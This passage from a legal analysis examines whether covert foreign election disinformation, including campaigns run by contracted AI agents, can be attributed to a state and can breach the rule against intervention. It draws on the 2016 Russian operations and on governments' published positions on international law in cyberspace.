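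If State A approves each message, most of the doubt about effective control disappears, because State A can then decide whether any post appears. The Tallinn Manual describes effective control as including the ability to cause the operation's activities and to stop them. An officer who only receives copies would not have the same power. A contractual right to halt the campaign would help State B's case, but a right that State A never used is weaker evidence than a record of refusals and edits.

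The last version, in which State A sets only a goal, is the hardest. State A has little role in planning, so overall control is doubtful, and it has no effective control over what follows. State B's best argument is again that F acted on State A's instructions. If State A told F to weaken a named party before a named election, it arguably ordered an identifiable operation, and on Crawford's view the posts fall within the terms of that instruction. If State A asked only for "better relations" with State B, F chose the operation. On facts like these, the International Court's approach could reach further than overall control, because it does not require State A to stay involved after giving an instruction.

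State B also has an advantage because its complaint is about the campaign itself, while Bosnia and Nicaragua had to link their opponents to particular abuses within a larger war. If the campaign amounts to coercive intervention, an instruction to run it is an instruction to commit the unlawful act. State B faces the same difficulty only if it complains about something State A did not ask for, such as posts that incite violence when State A had asked for argument.

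### Does it matter that agents wrote the posts?

In the table, the result depends on how much State A left to F, and the agents' freedom has little effect. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (Schmitt, 2020) argues that autonomy can make an operation harder to trace but does not make legal attribution harder, because attribution depends on the relationship between the state and the people conducting the operation. If State A's own intelligence officers ran the agents, the posts would be State A's conduct whether or not anyone had anticipated them.

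Haataja reaches a similar conclusion about contractors in the volume edited by Liivoja and Väljataga. He treats an autonomous system as a tool and the contractor as the actor. He argues that the state's instructions become part of the system's programming, even if the system learns and its exact behaviour is unforeseeable. If the state had effective control of the contractor when it programmed and deployed the system, the lack of a human operator afterwards does not prevent attribution to the state.

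This argument is persuasive as long as the system still pursues the goal people gave it. Haataja was thinking mainly of malware and repeatedly used the example of Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear facility. A language-model agent that invents new arguments and chooses new audiences has more room to depart from its instructions, so it may be harder to decide whether a given post was part of the operation. But this freedom does not make the agent an independent person whose conduct can't be attributed to anyone else.

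### Which test applies to cyber operations, and should it be looser?

Haataja describes effective control as the generally accepted standard, and the Tallinn Manual applies it to cyber operations. Not all governments have committed to one of the two labels. In its 2021 statement on cyber operations, Germany required control over the specific operation but did not expect the state to know or influence every detail, especially technical ones. On that view, State A could not escape responsibility merely because its officers did not understand how F's agents chose their words.

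The case for a looser test is largely that orders are hard to prove. Cassese quotes the Spanish government's view, on officials who exceed their orders, that in most cases there would be no practical way of proving whether the agent had acted on orders. Proof is even harder for covert online campaigns. The contras needed years of weapons, training and salaries, which left witnesses and budgets behind. A government can now hire a small firm for one election with a short brief, and AI agents can do the work that once needed an office full of staff, any of whom might have talked. Under the overall control test, State B could prove a pattern of planning and support without having to find the order.

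The principle that the International Court of Justice defended offers a good reply. Governments pay and coordinate with many companies, broadcasters and campaign groups abroad, and a looser test would make them responsible for choices those groups made themselves. It would also widen the right to take countermeasures, since a government that attributed a campaign too readily could break its own obligations in response. Courts may better address a problem of proof by drawing inferences from the available evidence than by changing what a claimant has to prove. State B can still complain about State A's own payments and brief, as Nicaragua did successfully.

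Overall control might not help much against cheap, automated proxies anyway. The Tadić judges designed the test for groups whose members follow a chain of command, and kept the requirement of specific instructions for individuals and for groups "not militarily organised". At one point, though, they extended overall control to "any other hierarchically organised group", which might include a company like F. If F has fifty employees and several managers, State B can at least make that argument. If one freelancer can run the same campaign with AI agents, there is no group of people to control, and the tribunal's reasoning leads back to the stricter test for individuals.

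## The 2016 United States election: whether covert persuasion can be coercion

Even if State B can attribute F's accounts to State A, it still has to show that false accounts can coerce a state. Lawyers debated that question in detail after the Russian campaign around the 2016 United States presidential election, which investigators documented unusually well and which involved no open threats.

### A troll farm and an intelligence service

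Special counsel Robert Mueller, who led the criminal investigation, concluded in *Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election* (2019) that the Russian government had interfered "in sweeping and systematic fashion", mainly through two operations.

The Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St Petersburg, ran the first. Yevgeniy Prigozhin, a Russian businessman with reported ties to President Vladimir Putin, funded it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary to Volume I* of the same report, the agency set out in 2014 and 2015 to undermine the American electoral system in general, and by early 2016 was supporting Donald Trump and disparaging Hillary Clinton. Its employees posed as American citizens and grassroots groups, bought advertisements in Americans' names, and organised rallies in the United States by contacting real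 Trump supporters. LSU's summary, *Russia and The Mueller Report*, reports that the agency bought about 3,500 Facebook advertisements for $100,000. One of its invented groups, United Muslims of America, had more than 300,000 followers.

In November 2017 a Facebook representative testified that the company had found 470 agency-controlled accounts, which had made 80,000 posts between January 2015 and August 2017. According to DFRLab's *Mueller Report Roundup* (2019), Facebook estimated that the accounts had reached up to 126 million people, and Twitter notified 1.4 million people that they might have been in contact with a Russian-controlled account. These figures measure possible exposure and don't show how many people changed their minds.

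Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, ran the second operation. In March 2016 it began breaking into the email accounts of people working for the Clinton campaign, including its chairman, John Podesta. In April it entered the networks of two Democratic Party committees. It stole hundreds of thousands of documents and began releasing them in June through two invented personas, DCLeaks and Guccifer 2.0, and later through WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks began publishing Podesta's emails on 7 October, less than an hour after the press published a damaging video of Trump.

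The GRU is a state organ, so its conduct is Russia's under Article 4. Attributing the troll farm's conduct to Russia is harder. The Senate Intelligence Committee described its campaign as part of a foreign government's covert support for a candidate. According to WABE's *Senate Report*, a news story on the committee's findings, the committee said that the troll farm worked "at the direction of the Kremlin". Article 8 is satisfied if Russia directed the specific campaign, but a political committee can use the word "direction" without meaning direction of a specific campaign. Much of the legal debate assumed attribution and went straight to whether there was a breach.

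### What Washington called unlawful

On 7 October 2016 two American agencies announced that the Russian government had directed the thefts, and that the thefts and disclosures were "intended to interfere with the US election process". On 29 December President Barack Obama imposed sanctions, citing Russian efforts to undermine "established international norms of behavior", but he did not name a rule of international law. Schmitt (2018), in *“Virtual” Disenfranchisement*, found that the Obama administration never alleged a breach of such a rule. He also found that the Trump administration, whose president disputed that any meddling had affected the vote, was silent on the point.

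The U.S. Department of Justice did conclude that both operations were crimes under domestic law. It charged people involved in the social media campaign with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the agencies that regulate foreign influence in elections, and it charged Russian intelligence officers with conspiring to break into computers. But conduct can be a crime in the target country without breaching international law. Spying is the usual example, since states routinely punish foreign spies and most international lawyers think international law does not forbid spying as such.

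Two days after the vote, Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, set out the US view of election interference in a speech. He said a state would clearly violate the rule of non-intervention if it used a cyber operation to interfere with another country's ability to hold an election or to manipulate the results. Russian hackers had entered the systems of some state and local election boards, but apparently did not affect any votes. Russia's conduct therefore fell largely outside Egan's examples.

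The government may have been cautious because it wanted to remain free to run similar operations itself. Schmitt lists American covert operations to influence elections from the 1950s to the 1980s, including in Guatemala, Iran and Chile. Keitner (2020), in *Foreign Election Interference and International Law*, sees the same tension in the law more generally, since states want to constrain others while preserving their own freedom of action.

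### Looking for the threat

Ohlin (2017), in *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, assumed that Russia was responsible and assessed the campaign as a whole. Coercion is usually understood to mean that one state threatens another with a consequence unless it does something, and the other complies because it finds the consequence intolerable. Ohlin looked for anyone Russia had coerced in this way.

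Russia might have coerced the voters by implying that it would cooperate with a Trump administration and make trouble for a Clinton one. It might have coerced Clinton herself by letting her understand that the leaks would continue unless she softened her policy towards Moscow. But it was unclear whether Russia had made any such threat or offer, even implicitly. Ohlin also doubted that the American electorate could be equated with the American state, which is the only possible victim of an unlawful intervention.

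Ohlin considered whether a looser idea of coercion would cover the 2016 case. In *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the US Supreme Court held that Congress had coerced the American states by threatening to withdraw all their funding for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, unless they expanded it. Congress had no duty to provide the money, yet the Court called the threat "a gun to the head". So a threat can be coercive even if the threatened act is lawful. That removes one obstacle, but there must still be a threat. Ohlin concluded that the hacking was "certainly corrosive" to democracy but that it was "genuinely unclear" whether it was coercive. Three years later, in an interview with the Center on National Security (2020), he still thought the events of 2016 fitted the concept badly.

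Other rules were also hard to apply. Ohlin considered the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty that protects correspondence and so might cover the stolen emails. But the American government has long maintained that most of the treaty does not apply outside a state's own territory, so it could hardly accuse Russia of violating it from Moscow. *Roadmap for Fighting Election Interference* argues that the ban on force is no better suited, because online disinformation does not destroy anything or disable computers.

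Ohlin also accepted that some foreign persuasion is plainly lawful. The United States has dropped leaflets on foreign countries and broadcasts around the world through the Voice of America, and South Korea has aimed loudspeakers at the North. Nobody would deny, he wrote, that Putin could have gone on Russian state television and urged Americans to vote for Trump. A political purpose alone therefore does not make a foreign government's persuasion unlawful. In these cases, though, the audience can usually tell who is speaking, while the Internet Research Agency worked hard to hide its identity.

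### Whether a hidden speaker takes away the choice

The Tallinn Manual defines coercion as an act designed to deprive another state of its freedom of choice. Schmitt, who directed the project, thought the false personas might meet this definition. He reasoned that voters could not fairly evaluate what they read because they did not know a foreign power was manipulating them, and that this distorted their control over their own government. On this argument, the deception arguably turned influence into intervention, and Russia could lawfully have published the same words under its own name.

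Schmitt made a similar argument about the leaked emails, which were genuine. He argued that Russia had tainted the electoral process by obtaining them through means that American law and most other legal systems prohibit. This argument is weaker than the one about personas. A voter can judge a genuine email on its contents, and newspapers often publish leaked documents. Russia's role was not entirely hidden either. The Democratic committee had publicly blamed Russian hackers in June, and by late July the press was reporting that American intelligence agencies agreed. The government formally accused Russia on the day the first Podesta emails appeared. By then a voter who followed the news could have discounted the leaks as a Russian operation, whereas a follower of United Muslims of America had no reason to suspect Russian involvement.

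Schmitt acknowledged that lawyers disagree about causation. Some of the Tallinn experts thought that an act must cause the coercive effect directly, as when a hacker changes the election result. A majority, including Schmitt, accepted indirect causation, which has to be allowed if influencing voters is to count as coercion. He also thought it legally irrelevant whether Russia had swayed the outcome, because the rule requires an intention to have a coercive effect, not success. Trump's claim that the Russians had no impact on the vote would therefore not have been a defence, even if true.

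Hiding the source of a message is hard to treat as coercion. Someone who lies about who they are makes their argument harder to judge, but the listener can still reject it, and voters in 2016 had many other sources of information. However, the law does not always require a threat before it protects a choice. In contract law, fraud can undo an agreement even though the victim signed willingly. The R Street Institute similarly points out that the law often regulates deception in other fields, and it argues for reading the non-intervention rule to cover covert deception campaigns. But a court setting aside a contract normally asks whether the lie induced this person to sign, and that test cannot be applied to an electorate.

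Wheatley (2021), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-Intervention Principle*, goes further than Schmitt. He breaks coercion into three steps: one state wants another to act in a particular way and will not leave the outcome to chance; it uses threats, force or "coercive manipulation"; and the other state acts as intended. Including manipulation is important because it requires no threat. Wheatley concludes that hacking an election is always coercive, as are fake news operations designed to change how people vote and disinformation campaigns meant to paralyse policy.

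His conclusion seems broader than his definition allows. Russia may have wanted Trump to win, but it could not expect 470 Facebook accounts to make the result certain. According to the intelligence agencies' assessment, which Schmitt summarises, Russia shifted to undermining a future Clinton presidency once it appeared that she would win. A government that plans for its preferred candidate to lose is hoping to influence the vote without being certain of the result. The third step also requires the target to actually do what the foreign power wants. If nobody can show that the campaign changed the result, it is hard to see how this step is met, unless a smaller effect on voters is enough.

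### Coercion by threat and coercion by taking control

Milanovic (2023) argues in *Revisiting coercion as an element of prohibited intervention in international law* that much of the confusion comes from using "coercion" to mean two different things.

In the first model, coercion as extortion, a state makes a demand about a matter that another state is entitled to decide, and threatens harm if that state refuses. Sometimes it also carries out the threat. The victim still has a choice, but the pressure has changed the consequences of each option. Saudi Arabia and its allies used this kind of pressure in 2017, when they cut off Qatar and gave it thirteen demands, including the closure of the television network Al Jazeera. Ohlin was looking for this kind of coercion in 2016.

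In the second model, coercion as control, the foreign state makes no demand but deprives the victim of control over a decision. Milanovic offers several accepted examples that the extortion model cannot explain, such as funding rebels or recognising a breakaway region as a state too early. The International Court of Justice held that United States funding of the contras was an intervention, and it did not need to find that the United States had issued an ultimatum. A hacker who changes the vote count in a foreign election replaces the government's decision about who won rather than trying to influence it.

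The two models differ on three matters that are important for covert campaigns:

- **Intent.** A state that issues a threat necessarily intends the other to comply, so proof is rarely a problem. Under the control model the matter is unsettled. If malware aimed at a foreign army's network spreads by accident to the election commission and disrupts the vote, the attacker has deprived the state of control without meaning to. Milanovic leans towards requiring an intention to deprive, because otherwise the rule would become very broad.
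- **The victim's knowledge.** Extortion cannot work on a victim who is unaware of the threat. Control often works best in secret, since a government that knew someone had altered its vote count would hold the election again. Milanovic therefore rejects any requirement that the victim know, which would exempt the most successful operations.
- **The threshold.** For extortion, everybody accepts threats of unlawful force. The law could also count threats to violate the victim's rights, or threats of severe harm that is otherwise lawful, and Milanovic would include the last of these. For control, he favours asking how severely the act affects the state's ability to decide. Under both models he would count failed attempts, just as a coup plot that the authorities expose in time is still an intervention by the state that paid for it.

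The second point explains why Ohlin's search was bound to be difficult. The Internet Research Agency's personas worked only if nobody knew Russia was involved, but a state must make a threat known to extort anything with it.

### Personas, leaks and vote counts

The two models give quite different results for the two operations of 2016 and for the vote tampering that Egan described.

| Act | Coercion as extortion | Coercion as control |
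|---|---|---|
| Covert personas | No, because nobody makes a demand | Disputed; depends on how severe the effect is |
| Hack-and-leak | Only if the thief demands something of the state first | Doubtful, because the state still runs its election |
| Altered vote counts | No, unless the hacker uses them as a threat | Yes, if intended, and probably even if the attempt fails |

Milanovic accepts that a disinformation campaign could in principle severely affect a state's control of its political system, but he finds the effect hard to measure. An expert can establish that a hacker moved 50,000 votes from one candidate to another. It is much harder to establish how many voters a fake persona persuaded, or how many already agreed with it. He also leaves open whether a state that funds a foreign political party is coercing anyone, and whether it matters that the funding is secret. If lawyers cannot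 agree about secret funding for a real party, they are unlikely to agree about secret support from fake personas.

The 2016 personas sometimes tried to reduce turnout. Some told Black Americans that Clinton did not deserve their vote. A person who stays home because of that argument has still made a decision, however dishonest the speaker was. A false message that polling day is Wednesday would be different, because a voter who believed it would lose the vote without deciding not to cast it. The control model fits this second kind of message much better, and both kinds can easily appear in the same campaign.

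Hack-and-leak could become extortion with a small change to the facts. If the GRU had privately shown the emails to the American government and promised to destroy them if the United States lifted sanctions on Russia, Russia would have backed a foreign policy demand with a threat. Publishing true information might not itself be unlawful, but blackmail often consists of threatening to do something lawful. The case would be less clear if Russia had made the same threat to Clinton as a candidate, because the rule protects states and covers pressure on private people only when it is a way of coercing the state.

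The GRU took control of the Democrats' correspondence and published it without demanding anything, while the United States government kept control of the election. An attack that shut down a party's website and email in the last days of a campaign would come closer to coercion as control, because it would stop the party from addressing voters. Schmitt thought that such an attack could qualify as intervention even though a party is not part of the government.

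### Doing without coercion

Some lawyers would avoid these difficulties by relying on a rule that does not require a threat or any other form of coercion. Ohlin proposed using the right of self-determination, a people's right to decide its own political future. He argued that lawyers had misidentified the victim by relying on the rule on intervention, which protects the state. In his view, the Russian campaign interfered with the American people's expression of its political will and tried to substitute Russia's preference.

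Ohlin answered three objections. The first is that lawyers mostly invoke self-determination when a people wants to form a state, as colonies did. He saw no reason why the right should disappear once the state exists. The second is that it is hard to say Russia distorted the people's will when the election is how that will is established. Ohlin replied that lawyers often reason about what would have happened otherwise, and that without the interference the election would have gone quite differently. He offered no measurement to support this large factual claim. The third is that the United States has meddled in foreign elections too. Ohlin answered that a violator can also be a victim, and that interfering in a dictatorship differs from interfering in a genuinely democratic election.

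This last distinction could be risky, because each state would decide for itself which elections are genuine. In Nicaragua the Court refused to accept the Sandinistas' ideology as a justification for United States intervention, and a government planning a covert campaign can usually find faults in its target's democracy. Self-determination also leaves open which foreign influence is wrongful. Ohlin accepted that Putin could openly endorse a candidate, so the violation must lie in the "illicit" character of the interference. If "illicit" means deceptive, his argument relies on much the same feature of the campaign as Schmitt's.

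Helal's 2025 study of the drafting records takes a different approach, arguing that coercion was never essential to the rule against intervention. This goes further than his *On Coercion in International Law* (2019), which complained that neither courts nor scholars had defined coercion.

The text of the 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations gives this argument some support. Its opening paragraph on intervention condemns "all other forms of interference" against a state's political elements without mentioning coercion, which appears only in the next paragraph. The contents list of an earlier United Nations report on the drafting has separate headings for the meaning of "intervention" and for activities aimed against a state's political system. If the opening paragraph is a separate rule, a government that secretly runs hundreds of fake citizens in another country's election might well breach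 it.

The usual reply is that such a rule would forbid too much. Ambassadors try to influence their hosts' policies every day, and a commentary by CNAS (2020), an American think tank, describes open attempts to sway foreign opinion on trade or defence as part of traditional diplomacy. The rule would also outlaw international broadcasting and the nearly $7 million that the National Endowment for Democracy, an American non-profit, awarded to Russian activists and civic groups in 2016. States do these things constantly and have no intention of stopping, so it is very hard to believe that customary law bans them.

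There is also a historical reply in Stephen Schwebel's dissent in Nicaragua, which Jamnejad and Wood quote in *The Principle of Non-Intervention* (2009). Schwebel, the American judge, wrote that the customary rule had long been understood to prohibit "dictatorial" intervention. He disagreed with the majority about a great deal, but he too thought the rule covered only a severe kind of interference. By 2023, Milanovic could not find a single government that wanted to abandon the coercion requirement.

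The point about diplomacy shows that the rule needs a limit, but secrecy could also provide one. A rule against covert interference would not apply to ambassadors and broadcasters but would apply to the Internet Research Agency. But states have long used covert propaganda against one another, and Schmitt found that they seldom condemn election propaganda, truthful or not, as a breach of international law. State B could use the drafting history to argue against a narrow definition of coercion, though it would find it harder to persuade a court to drop the coercion requirement altogether.

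### When AI writes the posts

If the Internet Research Agency had used AI agents instead of staff, Ohlin's objection would be just as strong. Having AI write the posts would not add a threat to them, so the extortion model would still not apply. Using malware to change the vote count would still be coercion as control, whoever wrote the malware. The disputes about self-determination and the 1970 Declaration would not change, because they are about what the law protects.

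Schmitt's argument would become somewhat stronger if AI agents ran the accounts. An American who answered one of the agency's accounts in 2016 was wrong about the other person's nationality but right that it was a person. Someone in State B who answers one of F's accounts is wrong about both. Several hundred neighbours who seem to have reached the same view independently may be one group of agents following one brief. People often give weight to an opinion because many others appear to hold it, so this deception affects more of what voters rely on. But it is still deception about the speaker, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks that concealing the speaker's identity cannot be coercion. Using AI also does not by itself make a campaign unlawful. If State A's foreign ministry put an openly labelled chatbot online to argue for the gas contract, Schmitt's reasoning would give State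 B no ground for complaint.

Scale matters mostly under the control model. The Internet Research Agency's 80,000 Facebook posts average about 2,500 a month. A small group of agents could easily produce that many and also reply individually to everyone who responded. Greater output alone would not make the campaign more severe, because severity depends on what the target state loses. Most of the AI-made content that Anthropic found in its 2026 investigations attracted little or no authentic engagement, and posts that nobody reads do not deprive State B of control over anything. The legal position could change if agents became much better at changing minds in long private conversations, since State B might then be able to show a measurable effect. Even then, its voters would still have been able to vote, and lawyers disagree about whether changing their minds can ever count as a loss of control.

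AI may also make intent easier to prove. The Internet Research Agency instructed its employees in an internal memorandum to criticise Clinton and the other candidates "except Sanders and Trump". F's agents need similar instructions, and operators often keep these in files that the model reads before each session. If State B obtained those files, it could probably show that State A meant to damage a particular party in a particular election. It would be harder to show that State A meant to take the decision away from the voters, because an instruction to weaken a party is also consistent with ordinary campaigning. State A's ban on false statements about when and how to vote would help its defence here, since it suggests that the service wanted to win votes rather than stop people from voting.

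## National positions since 2018: where governments draw the line

Scholars have supplied most of the theories of coercion, but only states can make customary law. It develops over time through state practice and opinio juris (Visek 2025, *International Law and Cyberspace*). Opinio juris is a state's belief that the law requires or allows what it is doing. In 2018 the British attorney general set out how the ban on intervention applies to cyber operations. Since then many more governments have published national positions on how they think international law applies to such operations.

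### Who has published a position, and what it is worth

Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, a chapter in a book from the UN's disarmament research institute, count 23 states that had published a position by December 2021, when a UN working group open to all member states began four years of talks on cyber security. Twelve more published during the talks, and Belgium and Slovenia did so afterwards, bringing the total to 37. The African Union issued a common position for its 55 members in January 2024, and the European Union did so for its 27 in November 2024. Without double counting, about a hundred states have now stated a view, alone or through one of these bodies. The 37 include all five permanent members of the Security Council, as well as Iran, Israel, Brazil and Kenya. India and Indonesia spoke in the talks but are not among the 37.

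A national position is good evidence of what a government believes the law to be. It is weaker evidence of practice, and states' record of covert election propaganda conflicts with their stated positions. Governments also draft these documents cautiously. The German government's *On the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2021) has a footnote warning readers not to infer anything from what it leaves out. Iran's 2020 statement gives the view of its armed forces. Some of the agreement comes from states copying one another. Australia's 2020 example of an unlawful election operation repeats the British example of 2018 almost word for word, and Israel quotes the American one.

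National positions can still affect behaviour before they settle the law. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that Defense Department lawyers must "tread carefully" over a proposed operation even if only a few states had publicly called such conduct a prohibited intervention. A government will also find it awkward to defend conduct it has publicly condemned.

Gronke and Steinbrecher report that the agreed language on intervention in the UN talks hardly changed from the first annual report to the last, although Singapore, Estonia and Mexico all raised election interference. Russia and several other states wanted a new treaty because they thought existing law left gaps.

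### Vote tampering and open persuasion

In the passages on intervention that CCDCOE collects, the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Australia, New Zealand, Denmark and the Czech Republic all describe using cyber means to alter an election result as an intervention, or as something that could be one. In Canada's example, which has more conditions, a hacker disables the election commission days before the vote, preventing a significant number of citizens from voting and ultimately influencing the outcome.

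They also agree about open persuasion. Austria accepts that one state's representatives may openly criticise another's human rights record on social media. Canada contrasts coercion with "public diplomacy, criticism, persuasion, and propaganda". The Czech Republic excludes propaganda from the rule unless it breaks another specific rule, such as the ban on inciting genocide. Neither Canada nor the Czech Republic makes an exception for propagandists who hide their identity, which weakens State B's case.

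The British position on coercion has changed, but its election examples are nearly the same. In 2022 Suella Braverman, then attorney general, said that coercion did not have to force a state into a particular act, and that depriving a state of its freedom of control over matters it may decide for itself was enough. This is close to the model of coercion as control. But her election examples were interfering with vote-counting systems and causing malfunctions that stopped people from registering to vote. Covert personas fit her definition only if distorting what voters know counts as taking control away from the state, and she did not say that it does.

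The Netherlands kept the older definition in its 2019 position, under which coercion means compelling a state to do something it would not otherwise do voluntarily, and the goal must be to change that state's behaviour. The Dutch government opened its discussion with attempts to influence elections through social media and said that the ban on intervention limits them, but it did not specify the limits. State A wants to influence State B's behaviour because it wants to keep the gas contract. But if the hostile party loses, State B's new government will keep the contract willingly, and State B would have to explain who had been compelled.

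### Disinformation

Governments disagree about how the rule of non-intervention applies to disinformation. Poland wrote in 2022 that a "wide-scale and targeted disinformation campaign" may break the rule, in particular when it results in civil unrest to which the state must respond. The words "in particular" mean that a campaign could also break the rule without causing unrest.

Austria's 2024 position gives an example that involves no violence or hacking. One state spreads false stories about corruption in another state's government, the public loses trust, and the government eventually resigns. Austria treats this as a violation. Its general statement is narrower, covering large-scale disinformation only if the aim is to compel the target state to change its behaviour.

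Costa Rica went furthest in 2023. It said electoral disinformation may be a prohibited intervention if it seeks to mislead voters about the vote itself, candidates, polls or results. It also defined coercion as depriving a state of the capacity to make "free and informed choices". By including "informed", Costa Rica made much of Schmitt's argument about the 2016 personas part of a government's position.

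Norway said in 2021 that hacking and leaking confidential information to alter an election result, by "unduly influencing public opinion", violates the prohibition of intervention, but that merely persuasive activity does not. By that standard, the hack-and-leak half of the 2016 campaign would be a violation. Presumably the theft makes the difference, though leaked emails also work by persuading voters.

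In *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025), New Zealand accepts that disinformation alone can be an intervention, giving the example of a prolonged, coordinated operation that significantly undermines a state's public health efforts during a pandemic. Its election examples, however, are a manipulated vote tally and an operation that deprives a significant part of the electorate of the ability to vote. Italy said only that it saw merit in further study of operations that manipulate voting behaviour.

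Two positions look broader because they leave out coercion. Iran treats sending mass messages to voters to affect a result as forbidden intervention, whether or not the messages are true. France wrote in 2019 that interference which causes or may cause harm to its political system may violate the rule against intervention. State B could no longer rely on that statement after France joined the Council of the EU's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024), under which an intervention is prohibited if it "coercively interferes" with matters a state may decide freely.

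The African Union's position supports State B on several points. It applies the rule against intervention to "instruments of information" as well as to armed, political and economic means. It defines coercion as a policy designed to "impose restraints on the will of a foreign State", and it does not require the target to lose all freedom of choice. It also treats unsuccessful attempts as unlawful. The rule forbids organising or funding private actors to intervene, which would cover State A's contract with F. The campaign must still be coercive to breach the rule. The African Union left that to case-by-case assessment, said the definition of coercion needed more study, and gave no example involving an election.

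The newest positions do not fill the gap. The EU's passage on intervention refers to interference with computer systems, cloud services and networks, and does not mention elections or disinformation. Slovenia, which published its position after the UN talks ended, gives the example of using cyber means to manipulate a state's internal processes. That might include an election, but Slovenia does not say so. New Zealand's 2025 update left its 2020 passage on intervention unchanged.

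### Germany's comparison of scale and effects

The German government gave the fullest account of how words could amount to intervention. In its view, a cyber operation may be prohibited intervention if its scale and effects are comparable to those of an offline act already recognised as coercive. Germany takes this measure of scale and effects from the Nicaragua judgment and also uses it to decide when a cyber operation counts as a use of force.

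In Germany's example, disinformation that provokes riots may be comparable to supporting insurgents, and so "akin to coercion". This applies only if the foreign state deliberately incites the violence and the violence significantly impedes the orderly conduct of an election and the casting of ballots.

The comparison weakens if any element is missing. Germany requires an intention to intervene, so a false story that starts a riot nobody planned would not qualify as intervention. A riot that leaves the polling stations open also differs somewhat from Germany's example. Even when every element is present, Germany says only that the campaign may qualify, after a detailed assessment.

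Germany also says that election operations involving no violence may be comparable to coercion if they "aim at and result in" a substantive disturbance of the political system, or even a permanent change to it. They might do so by significantly eroding public trust in state institutions, seriously impeding important state organs, or dissuading significant groups of citizens from voting, so that the election loses its meaning. Dissuading is a broader term than preventing. The 2016 posts that told Black Americans Clinton did not deserve their vote tried to dissuade them from voting, and could have fallen within this category if enough people had stayed home because of them.

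Germany requires a result here, so this part of its paper would not cover a failed campaign, however many posts F's agents produced. The African Union's rule on attempts would cover it if the campaign was coercive.

The Czech Republic, Ireland and Slovenia make a similar comparison with conduct outside cyberspace. The comparison is useful when the offline counterpart is clearly unlawful, such as support for an insurgency. The nearest counterpart to a campaign using several hundred invented citizens is probably the covert propaganda of the Cold War, which states rarely called a breach of international law. The comparison therefore does not settle whether such a campaign against State B is unlawful.

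### Five messages sent to State B

The table covers five kinds of message that State A's television channel and F's agents could send voters in the week before the election. It assumes that each message reaches a large audience and that State A is legally responsible for it. No government has given an opinion on these exact messages, so the entries are inferences from each government's wording and examples. "Probably" means that the wording points towards a prohibited intervention.

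| Message | United Kingdom and United States | Canada and New Zealand | Germany | Poland | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A's television channel criticises the party under its own name | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Covert personas give opinions about the party | Probably not | Probably not | Only if trust or turnout suffers badly | Unclear | Possibly |
| A faked video shows a candidate taking a bribe | Probably not | Probably not | Only if trust or turnout suffers badly | Possibly, in a wide campaign | Probably |
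| Posts give the wrong voting date | Unclear | Probably, if many people miss the vote | Probably, if many people miss the vote | Possibly, in a wide campaign | Probably |
| Posts call on people to blockade polling stations | Probably, if voting cannot go ahead | Probably, if many people cannot vote | Probably, if violence disrupts voting | Probably, if unrest follows | Probably |

The answers change very little when personas replace the television channel. Voters no longer know who is speaking, but that doesn't seem to matter much to most of these governments. State B's best authority for arguing that it does matter is Costa Rica's reference to informed choices, which is only one state's view.

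The faked video is false in its content as well as its source. Poland and Costa Rica might therefore treat it differently from the personas, since both write about disinformation and the personas may be offering only opinions. Germany would still consider the video's effect. A video that ruined one candidate would not obviously disturb the political system, but a series that convinced much of the public that every candidate was corrupt might. None of these governments mentions AI in its passages on intervention, so they would treat a video made with a generative model the same as one made with actors.

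A wrong voting date is a much smaller lie, but it comes closer to intervention in most of the columns because voters who believe it lose their vote. Whether it qualifies is unclear under the British and American positions, which focus on a state's ability to hold an election and on the result. State B would still hold its election on time, but some voters would miss it. State A's service banned such posts in its brief, which kept F away from the kind of falsehood that governments find easiest to condemn.

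The effect of the call for a blockade depends on whether people act on it. If nobody turns up, no one loses the ability to vote, and State B could rely only on a position that covers attempts. If crowds close the polling stations, the facts come close to Germany's example, especially if there is violence.

State B can assess the campaign's messages together. Germany accepts that election operations may be an intervention "either individually or as part of a wider campaign" that combines cyber and other methods. Opinions posted by personas might therefore count against State A if the same accounts later called for the blockade, because the opinions had built the audience for that call. They would add much less to State B's case if every message in the campaign was an opinion.

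### Whether sovereignty is a rule of its own

State B could avoid the argument about coercion if a less demanding rule applied. Many governments think sovereignty is one, because they treat it as a binding rule as well as a general principle and think a state can break it without coercing anyone.

The United Kingdom most clearly opposes a separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations. Braverman said in 2022 that the general concept of sovereignty was not "a sufficient or clear basis" for a specific cyber rule going beyond non-intervention. She argued that any prohibition must be clearly established in international law, and that governments must leave room for the legitimate activity that crosses borders online millions of times a second. The United States took no side in 2016, when the State Department's legal adviser said government lawyers were still studying when a cyber operation violates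 sovereignty.

The German government calls sovereignty "a legal norm in its own right", which may apply when the bans on intervention and force do not. The EU declaration takes the same position, so it also covers Finland, whose own position dates from October 2020. Gronke and Steinbrecher report that Austria, Brazil, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Switzerland were among the states that defended a stand-alone rule at the UN. Thailand did too. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, a news summary from a civil society project, describes South Korea's 2025 position as close to Thailand's on this point. Israel warned against using the group's reports to resolve the debate. The states did agree that conduct below the level of force may still be contrary to principles such as sovereignty or non-intervention, wording that is compatible with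 both sides' positions.

New Zealand takes a middle position, recognising a stand-alone rule online but saying that its exact boundaries need more state practice. The rule prohibits cyber operations that cause "significant harmful effects" on another state's territory, but not every unauthorised intrusion. CADE's report that the 2025 update expanded this commentary seems to be mistaken. MFAT's *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025), the foreign ministry's own announcement, lists changes on collective countermeasures, due diligence and humanitarian law. The paragraph that recognises the rule is identical to the one published in 2020.

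Most of the detail in these positions concerns damage to machines. Germany discusses physical harm and loss of function, and excludes negligible effects. F's accounts do not damage any machines, so this part of the rule would help State B only if F's agents also broke into a system, such as a news site or voter database.

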